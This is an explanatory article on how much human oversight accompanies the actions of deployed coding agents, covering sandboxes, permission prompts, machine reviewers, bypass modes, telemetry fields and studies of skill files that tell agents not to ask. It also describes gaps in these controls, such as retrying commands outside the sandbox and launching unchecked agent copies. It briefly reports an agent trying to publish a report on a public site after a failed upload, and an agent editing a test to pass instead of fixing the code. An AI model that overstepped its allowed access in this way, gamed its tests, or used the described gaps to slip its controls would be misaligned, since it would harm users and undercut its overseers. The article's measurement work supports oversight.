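# How much human oversight accompanies each action of a deployed AI agent

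## How agents act and how people supervise them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal a person has set. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends messages, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them. People oversee an agent by limiting what it can reach, approving single steps, stopping it partway, or checking its work when it has finished. In 2025 and 2026 companies have been selling agents that work for longer stretches between human checks, and there is now a small literature on measuring how much checking remains.

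Most of the evidence is about coding. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sampled about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. A coding task is therefore a good example of how an agent works.

### One task through the loop

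Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "fix the failing tests", the example request in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

An agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program around the model that engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI. The harness sends the model the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the programmer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular inputs, such as the shell with the command that starts the tests. The harness runs the command, appends the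 output to the conversation and sends the whole text back, so the model can use any error messages in its next reply. The loop stops when a reply contains a message and no tool call. By then, Bolin notes, an agent may have made hundreds of calls.

A tool call has no effect until the harness carries it out, so developers put their checks in the harness. Researchers usually count an agent's actions in tool calls. This unit is imprecise, because a single shell command can start a script that does many things.

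A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the programmer. In the example, all the steps fit into one turn. If the model had stopped halfway to ask whether the test or the code was wrong, the turn would have ended there, and the programmer's answer would have started another. A session is a series of turns in one continuous piece of work. If the programmer reads the result and asks for a tidier version, the agent starts a second turn in the same session. Anthropic ties a Claude Code session to one conversation in one directory, and users can close it and resume it later, so the time between a session's first and last messages is a poor measure of how long the agent worked.

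### Four points of oversight

The programmer can affect what happens by setting limits before the agent starts, approving individual actions, interrupting while it runs, and reviewing the result.

The main limit is a sandbox, a technical boundary on the files, networks and systems that the agent can reach. When OpenAI's own staff run Codex, the sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask a person (OpenAI, 2026). For the failing tests, the programmer might let the agent write only to the project folder. Sandboxes have known gaps. According to Bolin, Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool and leaves tools from other suppliers to enforce their own limits. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the project folder itself, and that the agent can retry a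 failed command outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a stricter setting. Users can also write rules in advance to deny or allow particular commands. Rules that deny a command apply in every mode. If the programmer writes a rule allowing the command that runs the tests, the agent can run it without asking each time.

A permission prompt is a request that a person allow one action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness requests approval before file edits and shell commands but lets the agent read and search the project freely. The programmer would get three prompts, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. A single approval can also cover several actions. Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of the session. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates, writes a plan and waits, and the programmer can accept the plan and allow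 the edits without further prompts in one keystroke.

Auto-approval means letting actions run without asking a person. A rule or setting can allow them, or a machine reviewer, a separate AI model, can allow or block them in the person's place. If a request would normally prompt the programmer once for an edit and twice for test runs, Claude Code's "accept edits" mode would remove only the edit prompt. Manual mode was the usual starting point until August 2026, when Anthropic announced a change for most subscribers in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Current versions start ordinary terminal sessions with the machine reviewer on, so a programmer who types the same request today will normally see no prompts.

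Bypass mode turns off almost all permission checks. Its command-line option is called "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic advises people to use it only inside an isolated machine. The harness still prompts the user when a command matches a rule the user wrote to require a prompt, or when it recognises a command that would delete something like the user's home directory. If nobody answers the deletion prompt in a terminal within two minutes, the harness refuses the command so that an unattended session can continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* links the option's appeal to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve, and some look for a way to make the prompts go away.

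The same model, given the same request, can thus stop three times or never. This fits the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

Interruption means stopping or redirecting the agent while it works. In Claude Code, the programmer can press a key to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction that reaches the model once the current calls have finished. If the agent starts editing the test to make it pass instead of fixing the faulty code, the programmer can intervene immediately only if they are watching. Otherwise they will find out afterwards, if at all.

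Review of the result is the most familiar of the four, since programmers already check one another's work by reading the diff, a listing of the lines that changed. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo the edits, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database or a deployed service. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading the diff can also miss harm, since a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

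Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers which of these checks they use. Of the respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 57% watched the output and intervened when needed, 56% inspected diffs and 53% restricted the agent's access. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. These figures are not reliable estimates for all programmers, because the researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, discarded 380 of 583 submissions (most of them because the respondent had finished too fast), and relied on self-reports. The survey also did not measure how many of an agent's actions each check covers.

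### The same loop outside coding

Bolin describes this loop as the core of every AI agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a software kit that lets other companies run Claude Code's loop inside their own applications. Agents differ mainly in their tools. A browser agent has tools that open an address or click a link, and the results come back as text or screenshots. A computer-use agent works the same way on a whole desktop, with mouse movements and keystrokes as its tool calls. A customer-service agent might look up an order, issue a refund and send a message. Anthropic found agents on its platform that triaged service requests, made restaurant reservations, sent meeting reminders and retrieved patient records.

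The four points of oversight exist for these agents too, but they don't all work as well. As Anthropic acknowledges, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. A message to a customer can't be run through a test suite or withdrawn once sent. The person in the conversation may also be poorly placed to supervise the agent. A customer talking to a service agent can decline a booking, but usually can't see the tool calls or change the permissions, and isn't responsible for the agent's actions. This also makes human involvement harder to measure. When Anthropic had Claude judge from transcripts whether a human was involved in each tool call, Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, partly because text from a person can appear in a transcript when nobody is steering the agent. The company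 therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

### The oversight ratio

The oversight ratio is the amount of human oversight divided by the amount of agent activity over the same period. One can measure oversight in reviews, interruptions or minutes of attention, and activity in actions, turns or hours of agent work.

In the failing-tests example, suppose the agent makes six tool calls: a test run, a search, two file reads, an edit and a second test run. In Manual mode the programmer is prompted for the edit and both test runs, which gives three reviews per turn, or 0.5 per action. In "accept edits" mode the programmer reviews only two of the six actions. If a rule also allows the test command, the programmer reviews none, as in bypass mode, although the two arrangements expose the programmer to quite different accidents. If the turn takes four minutes and the programmer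 watches for one of them, the ratio is 15 minutes of human attention per agent-hour. If the programmer splits the same attention among three such agents, the ratio falls to five minutes.

These measures of oversight can move in opposite directions. Anthropic found that people who have used Claude Code for longer let more sessions run without approvals, but also interrupt a larger share of turns. A claim that oversight is declining is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure. Sandboxes and standing rules are also hard to account for, because a limit that someone sets once may govern thousands of later actions without adding to the count of approvals or interruptions.

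One reason to measure human oversight is that agents can do damage. The software developer Simon Willison separates two dangers: accidents, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He worries more about prompt injection, but accidents can happen during ordinary work, without an attacker. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried instead to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The machine reviewer blocked it. Under the older arrangement, the block would have depended on a person reading an approval prompt.

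Serious accidents are rare, so a company that relies on counting them will learn slowly. The oversight ratio, the number of human reviews per action, can be measured immediately and affects how many accidents get through. Suppose agents take N actions, a fraction p of which would do damage. People review a fraction q before they run, and a reviewer who sees a dangerous action blocks it with probability c. If dangerous actions are as likely to be reviewed as harmless ones, the expected number that get through is N × p × (1 − q × c). With 10,000 actions, one in a thousand of them dangerous, half reviewed and half of the reviewed dangers caught, 7.5 get through. If only a tenth of actions are reviewed, the number rises to 9.5. If better models also halve the rate of dangerous actions, it falls to 4.75, even with far less human review. The oversight ratio corresponds only to q, so inferring risk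 from it also requires rough estimates of p, c and how bad each accident would be.

Measuring oversight also matters beyond any single action, because people who check their agents less may lose track of what the agents are doing, and then fail to stop them in time or to understand the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

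### Who holds the data

Data on how people supervise agents comes mostly from the agents' developers. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the product, and it has published one study of about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. For agents that customers build on its models, it sees only individual tool calls. It cannot reliably join these into sessions, and it cannot tell whether someone at the customer's company checks the work later. Anthropic notes that the figures exist because it chose to build the tools to collect them.

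Anthropic also chooses which figures to release and when. It reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, when it announced that machine review would become the default. These figures may well be accurate, but they were also the ones that best supported the decision, and outsiders cannot examine the sessions behind them.

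Organisations that deploy agents hold their own records. Codex can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions and tool results to the employer's systems. OpenAI says it uses these logs to see how often its network sandbox blocks an action or prompts for approval, but it doesn't give the counts. Third parties can also analyse exported logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed turns from Claude Code telemetry together with productivity data from GitHub, though that dataset is proprietary too. Researchers without such access can ask developers what they do, as Wu and colleagues did, but self-reports have weaknesses.

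## What counts as one action

Analysts calculating an oversight ratio have the most freedom in how they count agent activity. A permission prompt is a fairly distinct event, but an action may be a one-word edit or a script that rewrites a whole project. Two companies can therefore honestly report very different ratios for the same day's work.

### Candidate units

The usual unit is the tool call, which is convenient because the harness handles and records each one, but tool calls vary widely in size. An agent can change a file in one call or make the same changes in twenty small edits. If the harness prompts for every edit, the ratio is one review per action either way, though the programmer has to click through twenty prompts instead of one to check the same text. If the harness accepts edits automatically, the small edits add nineteen more unreviewed actions than a single call would, which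 lowers the session's ratio.

Shell commands are a finer unit than tool calls, but only for calls that run in a shell. Agents often chain several commands on one line, so a single call can run the tests, delete a folder and upload the result, with one approval prompt for all three. Counting each command separately fixes this, but not for scripts, where one command can do many things. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so such a rule covers nearly anything a program can do. The paper also reports a settings file that always allowed a command for starting another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. The original's log would record only that one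 command, whatever the new copy did.

Agents can also start subagents, which take on part of the job and report back. Three subagents that each explore a project separately may make thirty calls to find what one agent would have found in ten, and in both cases the person typed one sentence.

Turns reflect human involvement better, since each one normally starts with something a person typed. However, a turn can contain one call or several hundred, so the rate of interruptions per turn is a poor measure of how much work went unwatched. Analysts also define turns differently. Anthropic times each one from start to stop, whereas Jellyfish Research builds turns out of whole minutes. Its turns begin with the first minute of agent activity after a minute of user activity, and end just before the next minute of user activity. Its data doesn't distinguish interrupting the agent from adding context,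 so a user who adds a helpful sentence can split one long turn into two.

Sessions are easy to count but hard to compare. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell between August and December 2025. The company's interpretation is that staff were letting Claude do more by itself, but they could also have been splitting their work into shorter sessions.

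A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared project, and programmers usually review one another's work at this stage. The amount of agent activity behind each one varies a lot. In Jellyfish's data, the shortest 90% of turns produced 0.016 merged pull requests each, or about one for every 60 turns, while the longest 0.1% produced 0.178 each, or about one for every six. Counting pull requests also misses work that never produces one, such as investigating a fault or changing a live server.

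Completed tasks are closest to what an employer cares about, but somebody has to decide where a task ends and whether it succeeded. Anthropic had Claude judge whether its staff's sessions succeeded. Dividing by completed tasks also leaves out what agents did on failed tasks, unless the analyst adds it back.

### One session in several units

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to change the date format throughout a project, in a mode that asks for approval before edits and shell commands. The agent starts three subagents, each of which makes ten searches or file reads. It then writes a conversion script, runs it and runs the tests. That makes 36 tool calls, and the one that runs the script rewrites 400 files.

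Some tests fail, and the programmer asks for a fix. The agent reads five files, makes seven edits and reruns the tests, which takes another 13 calls. When the programmer asks for a pull request, the agent makes one last call, which chains four commands to stage the changes, record them, upload them and open the request.

A standing rule allows the test command, and neither reading files nor starting subagents triggers a prompt. The programmer therefore answers ten prompts: one for writing the script, one for running it, seven for the edits and one for the chained line.

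| Unit | Number in the session | Human reviews per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, with the script and the chained line unpacked | 452 | 0.02 |
| Tool calls, including those of subagents | 50 | 0.2 |
| Tool calls by the main agent only | 20 | 0.5 |
| Turns | 3 | 3.3 |
| Sessions, pull requests or completed tasks | 1 | 10 |

Two of the ten prompts concerned shell calls. There were four shell calls containing seven commands, which gives 0.5 reviews per call but 0.29 per command.

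The analyst also has to choose between counting reviews and counting the operations they covered. The programmer's ten approvals covered 412 of the 452 operations, or 91%, because a single click let the script rewrite 400 files. It is correct to say either that the session had 0.02 reviews per operation or that a person approved 91% of its operations. The 91% figure is reassuring only if the programmer read the script.

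The ratio also changes when the agent divides its work differently. If the agent had done the searching itself in ten calls, the session would have had 27 tool calls and 0.37 reviews per call. If it had made the seven fixes with a second script, the programmer would have answered five prompts over 45 calls, or 0.11 per call. In both cases, the same project files would have changed. A new model or harness version can change how an agent divides its work, so a trend in reviews per tool call may have nothing to do with how people oversee the agent.

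### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI with enough raw counts to recompute the ratios. It illustrates Auto-review, the machine reviewer that takes the user's place when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Codex sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

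The reviewer thus approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0%. Another 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox, so 9,993 of 10,000 actions went ahead, or 99.93%. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have gone to the user, interrupting them for 7.2% of actions. With Auto-review, the user is interrupted for three in 10,000 actions, or 0.03%. This is a 240-fold reduction, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as "roughly 200x".

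OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the reviewer doesn't run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows. So in either mode, neither a person nor a machine made a decision about 92.8% of the actions. The sandbox limited the harm those actions could do. When the 99.93% figure counts them as "approved", it means only that nothing blocked them.

The 240-fold fall depends less on how actions are counted, because both modes have the same denominator. If Codex had split its file reads finely enough to double the total to 20,000 actions, both rates would have halved and the fall would still be 240-fold. But the comparison assumes that a person in manual mode would have answered all 720 requests one by one. Someone who approved a type of action for the whole session would have seen fewer prompts, and someone who had switched to Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox,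 would have seen none.

The other percentages depend on where the company sets the sandbox's limits. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios vary with use, environment and configuration, and they describe many of the requests that need approval as mundane network calls or simple scripts. If an administrator decided that 360 of the 720 requests were harmless and let the sandbox allow them, manual stops would drop from 7.2% to 3.6% of actions. The reviewer's approval rate would also drop, from 99.0% to 98.1%, even though it denied the same seven requests. The share of all actions that went ahead would stay at 99.93%.

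Trębacz and colleagues don't define an action, so it is unclear whether a line of chained commands counts as one or several. The snapshot also has no category for commands that a user's own rule lets out of the sandbox without review, such as those beginning with "python". In a separate sample of internal work from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. The researchers compared its decisions with users' approvals, so the figure measures how rarely it blocks requests that users had approved, not how often it catches dangerous ones.

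### How logs record actions and decisions

Claude Code and Codex can both export their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, counts and traces. A trace records the steps set off by one request, with each step nested inside the one that caused it.

Claude Code logs a "tool decision" event when a tool call is accepted or rejected and a "tool result" event when a call has run. Both events carry an identifier for the call, so an analyst can join them. Claude Code logs no result for a rejected call, so counting results leaves out every attempt that a person or a rule stopped. Another identifier links events to the user prompt that triggered them, so an analyst can also count calls per request. These counts need care because Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns that it starts on its own.

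The decision event has a field for the source of the decision. When a person responds to a prompt in the terminal, the field records whether they approved once, approved and saved a rule, refused, or dismissed the prompt. Nearly everything else gets the value "config", including calls to inherently safe tools, calls that match a rule, calls that the permission mode allows, and calls under a permission the user granted earlier in the session. The event does not indicate which of these applied.

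In the invented session, the log would contain ten decisions by the user and 40 labelled "config". If the programmer had chosen at the first edit to allow edits for the rest of the session, later edits would also have been labelled "config". In bypass mode, all 50 decisions would have that label. An analyst can compute the share of calls that a person approved at a prompt, but can't tell from this field whether the rest were harmless file reads or commands that ran because someone had turned the checks off. A separate event records changes of permission mode during a session, which helps a little.

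Claude Code can also log the same choice differently depending on how it is running. If a user saves a rule in the terminal, that decision is logged under the user's label, and later actions that match the rule are logged as "config". In sessions run through Anthropic's software development kit or without an interactive terminal, later matches keep the user's label, so a single click can appear in the log as hundreds of human decisions.

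Logs also differ in how they treat machine reviewers. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, uses the same kind of event. Anthropic has added fields for the permission mode and the machine reviewer's verdict, but still records the source of the reviewer's decisions as "config". An analyst who reads only the source field would mix machine-reviewed calls with calls that nothing reviewed. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) describes a change to Codex that gives machine approvals their own source, separate from users and settings. Cline, another coding agent, marks whether each tool use was auto-approved.

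For scripts and chained commands, Anthropic offers a field that classifies a shell line by its first program. A line that runs a package manager and then deletes a folder would be recorded as a package-manager command. Administrators can turn on logging of the full text, but a script's name doesn't reveal what the script does. The script's inner steps appear in the trace only if the script sends its own OpenTelemetry records, which Anthropic then nests under the one tool call. Subagents are easier to handle because their calls carry identifiers for the subagent and for any subagent that started it, so the main agent's 20 calls can be separated from the full 50.

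According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex counts tool calls per turn, newly started agents and the outcome of each approval request, including whether the user approved once or for the session. The tool-call count includes the tool's name, such as "shell", but not the command. Ordinary security software can record some of the missing detail, because it logs processes starting, files changing and attempts to connect to the network, whichever script caused them. OpenAI uses its security software to flag unusual activity on a machine, and the Codex logs to find the original request and the approval decisions behind that activity.

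OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give some of these fields common names. Claude Code uses those names for the model, the response and the tool call's identifier, but its approval fields have Anthropic's own names. A company that runs agents from several suppliers therefore has to work out for itself which approval decisions in one log match those in another.

Session counts can also be misleading. Claude Code adds one to its session counter when a user resumes an old session, although the session normally keeps its identifier, and when a user opens a dashboard of running agents. Jellyfish avoids this by counting distinct identifiers. It had no field that directly recorded how each session was launched, and it did not try to infer this from other fields, so it couldn't use the launch method to separate people at a keyboard from automated runs. Claude Code can now export such a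 field with its counts, but doesn't by default.

### Provider data and product data

A company that sells access to a model through an API, an interface for other companies' software, can see tool calls from thousands of customers in many industries. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic classified each sampled call along with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, but couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

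Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Suppose a coding agent and a booking agent each complete 100 tasks, with 200 calls per coding task and five per booking. The coding agent makes 20,000 of the 20,500 calls. If a person is involved in 80% of the coding agent's calls and 20% of the booking agent's, the average over all calls is 78.5%, but the average of the two agents' rates is 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work such as repeated file edits. Its finding that nearly half of tool calls were in software engineering does not necessarily mean that nearly half of agents were.

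Product data, by contrast, covers whole sessions, but only from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The product's settings also affect the results. Anthropic notes that its default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the change it saw as users gained experience may reflect people switching away from that default. For the same reason, figures from before and after the August 2026 switch to machine review will not be directly comparable.

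The study drew on both kinds of data, so it reports oversight in three units: auto-approval as a share of sessions, interruptions as a share of turns, and human involvement as a share of API tool calls. Converting between them would require knowing how many calls are in each turn and how many turns are in each session, and Anthropic doesn't have those numbers for API traffic.

### Which unit for which question

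No unit works for every purpose. The table pairs common questions with the unit that distorts the answer least.

| Question | Suitable unit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often can an agent affect something outside its sandbox without review? | Tool calls that cross the sandbox boundary | Changes when the company moves the boundary |
| How much damage could unreviewed actions do? | Operations, with scripts unpacked and weighted by consequence | Needs security logs as well as agent logs |
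| How heavy is the supervisor's workload? | Prompts per turn or per hour of the person's time | Ignores how hard each prompt is to judge |
| Are people checking finished work less than last year? | Merged pull requests or completed tasks | Tasks may grow as agents improve |
| How does oversight differ between industries? | API tool calls, averaged by customer before comparing | Misses checks outside the API |

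A ratio of reviews to actions should rarely count file reads and database deletions together. In the invented session, 40 of the 50 calls triggered no prompt, and 35 of those were searches and file reads. Excluding those 35 calls raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.67 reviews per call, which is closer to what a security team would want to know, although the count still includes unprompted test runs and subagent launches. Companies that publish a ratio could remove much of this guesswork by also releasing the numbers of prompts, tool calls, turns and sessions, as OpenAI did in part with its 10,000 actions.

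## How many actions skip human approval

The "config" label in Claude Code's logs covers several different ways an action can run without human approval. Anthropic and others have published rates for most of them, but these are hard to combine because some are shares of sessions, some are shares of users and one is a share of instruction files.

### Ways past the prompt

Claude Code has a built-in list of actions that don't need approval, mainly file reads, searches and read-only shell commands. In "accept edits" mode, according to Anthropic, the agent can also create, move and delete files inside the project folder without asking. Anthropic revises these lists, so the number of prompts can change even when users change nothing. In one release, Anthropic removed the prompt for read-only commands that contain wildcards. In early June it added a prompt, even in "accept edits" mode, before the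 agent writes to files that can run code, such as shell start-up files (Anthropic, 2026).

Users can extend the list with allow-rules, which can be as narrow as the test command or as broad as anything that starts with "python". Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt grants a similar permission in one click. Bypass mode drops nearly all prompts. In that mode, users can now also turn off the prompt for deleting something like the home directory, using a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

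Actions can also skip human approval through machine review, which Anthropic calls auto mode in Claude Code, or through add-ons called mods. Anthropic notes that the tool calls mods make no longer prompt the user for approval, even where the user has written a rule that requires it.

A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Some skills include an instruction not to ask the user. This doesn't change the harness's permissions, but it can stop the agent from asking questions it would otherwise ask, or lead it to run commands with an option that skips another program's confirmation prompt.

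### Which rates add up

For every route except skills, the natural rate is the number of calls the route let through divided by all the calls the agent attempted. If the analyst credits each call only to the route that settled it, these shares add up to 100% when combined with the shares of calls that a person approved or that were refused.

The 50-call date-format session has 35 searches and file reads, three subagent launches, eight file changes, two test runs that match a rule, one run of a conversion script and one chained line that uploads the result. The table shows what would let each call through under four arrangements. The second column assumes that when the first prompt for a file change appears, the programmer allows all later edits.

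| What let the call run | Manual mode | Manual mode, later edits allowed | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in list | 38 | 38 | 43 | 0 |
| Rule for the test command | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Don't ask again" | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine reviewer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bypass mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A person | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All 50 calls are attributed to bypass mode, although 40 would have run without a prompt anyway. In auto mode, the machine reviewer decides on only five: the script, the chained line and the three subagent launches. Anthropic wrote in its August announcement that auto mode "routes each tool call through a classifier", but according to its documentation, reads skip the classifier, as do edits to ordinary files in the project folder. Counting every action in an auto-mode session as machine-reviewed would therefore overstate the amount of review, in this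 case tenfold.

A missing prompt doesn't always mean that an unapproved action ran. Claude Code has a mode for unattended jobs that refuses every call that would otherwise prompt a person. Sessions in this mode have no prompts or human approvals, but they are among the more tightly restricted.

### Anthropic's figures

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. The data covered interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic describes full auto-approval sessions as running without any manual approval, so they could have used bypass mode or had rules that happened to cover every command.

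Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to both accumulating trust and the default settings of the time. The mix of users may also matter. Someone who signed up on the first eligible day and had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged nearly five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have turned off the prompts in their first week. Following the same users over time would separate changes in habits from differences between heavy and light users.

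In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It said 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it called essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

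It is unclear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, 48% of active users have rules that amount to allowing anything, and in the second, about 24% do. The first reading fits the numbers, since 5 and 43 nearly add up to 49.5, but it would mean that only 1.5% of users have nothing but narrow rules, such as one for the test command, which seems low. Either way, the share of users with a rule will tend to rise over time, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. That share is also a poor guide to how many actions the rules let through, since one user's Python rule may match one command a week and another's may match hundreds a day.

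Anthropic also reported that about 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who once silenced the prompt for a test command and people who turned off every check. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, a figure that excludes sessions that switched to it later and all non-interactive runs.

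These figures can't be added together. The share of users with a rule and the share who had bypassed or silenced prompts sum to 111.5%, so if both describe the same users, at least 11.5% of them are in both groups. The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode probably overlap heavily with the sessions that the February study counted as full auto-approval. Calculating the share of actions that no person approved would require the counts in the table above for real sessions.

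Anthropic does have a rate per action, though a weaker one, for agents that customers build on its models. In the February study, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement. Because the estimates of human involvement are upper bounds, at least 27% of calls probably had no person involved. The share of calls that a person individually approved must be lower than 73%, because that figure also includes calls where someone only took part in the conversation. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

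### Figures from other companies

OpenAI has published less about its users' settings. Trębacz and colleagues did not say what percentage of internal users had blanket Python rules. They see these rules as one of three ways people respond to too many prompts, along with switching to Full Access and approving commands without understanding them. Actions allowed by blanket rules or Full Access would show up as having skipped approval, but commands approved without understanding would appear in the logs as fully overseen.

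They also reported that by the end of April most Codex desktop use inside OpenAI ran under Auto-review, measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Long jobs use the most tokens and are the ones people most want to leave running, so Auto-review could cover most tokens but only a minority of sessions.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a program that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, wrote before auto mode existed. The program sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90%. It sent sensitive actions to a person over Slack. The 90% figure comes from one prototype, but it is a rate per action, unlike Anthropic's June figures.

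These numbers cover only Claude Code, Codex and agents built on Claude. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding tools have their own settings and users, so the rates may not apply to them.

### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied the instructions in skill files. They started from a dataset of 3.8 million files in public GitHub repositories, about half of them exact copies. After removing duplicates, non-English files and files that weren't skills, they had 1.53 million. They split each file into sentences, bullets, table cells and lines of code, then used 36 search patterns, such as "without asking", to find the 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight.

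Pattern matching can't distinguish "push without confirmation" from "never push without confirmation". Sanko and Tian therefore labelled 2,097 passages by hand, marking whether each gave an instruction about oversight and whether it left people with more or less control. On a test set of 400 passages, the human coder and a language model that labelled them independently agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then trained a detector on the labelled passages and ran it on the rest.

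It found that 5.8% of the skills, about 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosened oversight. In the hand-labelled sample, 34% of the loosening instructions used permission flags, such as an installer option that answers yes to every question. Another 27% told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16% told it not to stop. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in settings such as automated test runs.

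Instructions that tightened oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills and outnumbering loosening ones by 2.7 to one in the hand-labelled sample. But the two kinds don't necessarily offset each other. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, and no higher odds of containing a tightening one.

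The 88,000 is probably an undercount. On the test set, the detector found 61% of the loosening passages, and about 70% of the passages it flagged were loosening. The search patterns are a bigger source of error. After checking 250 random skills in full, the researchers estimated that the patterns had picked up only 32% of loosening instructions, with a range of 14% to 75%. However, their definition is broad and includes lines like "don't stop at the first failure", which may not skip any check by a person.

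The 5.8% figure is a share of skills, not of actions. The study measures what skill files contain, not how often agents load them or follow their instructions. If an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode reads "push without confirmation" in a skill, the harness still prompts for approval when the agent tries to push. Auto mode has no such prompt, and Anthropic's documentation says it nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when a skill explicitly relies on questions.

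A small number of authors wrote most of the text that loosens oversight. Half of its occurrences come from 960 wordings, 1.1% of the distinct ones, and people who copy a skill rarely change its instructions about oversight. Many users therefore run agents with loosened oversight because of someone else's decision. The agents' default settings have the same effect on a larger scale.

### Changes of default in 2026

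At the start of 2026, Claude Code still defaulted to Manual mode, so a session ran without prompts only if someone had turned them off. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path between approving everything and skipping all checks. Auto mode was optional, was available first on Team plans, and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

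Even as an option, auto mode makes the earlier measurements harder to interpret. If people switch to it from bypass mode, the share of sessions in bypass mode falls. This is in a sense a return to caution, but nobody is approving more actions than before.

Codex gained Auto-review in late April, also as an option. A user who switches to it from the default mode goes from answering nearly all the requests that cross the sandbox boundary to answering almost none. A user who switches from Full Access was answering none and now has a reviewer. Only the second user has clearly gained oversight, though the share of that user's actions that a person approves stays near zero.

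Over the next three months Anthropic made auto mode available to more people. It added auto mode to its Pro plan in the week of 18 May and to three outside cloud platforms in early June, where customers had to opt in until July. Auto mode's share of sessions could have risen throughout this period just because more accounts had access to it.

In July, Anthropic also renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual" but kept "default" as its name in settings files. In a file from September, "default" therefore means Manual, which is not the mode most users get if they do nothing.

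The largest change came on August 14, when auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and on the cloud platforms so that administrators could evaluate it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though they might get a one-time prompt to switch.

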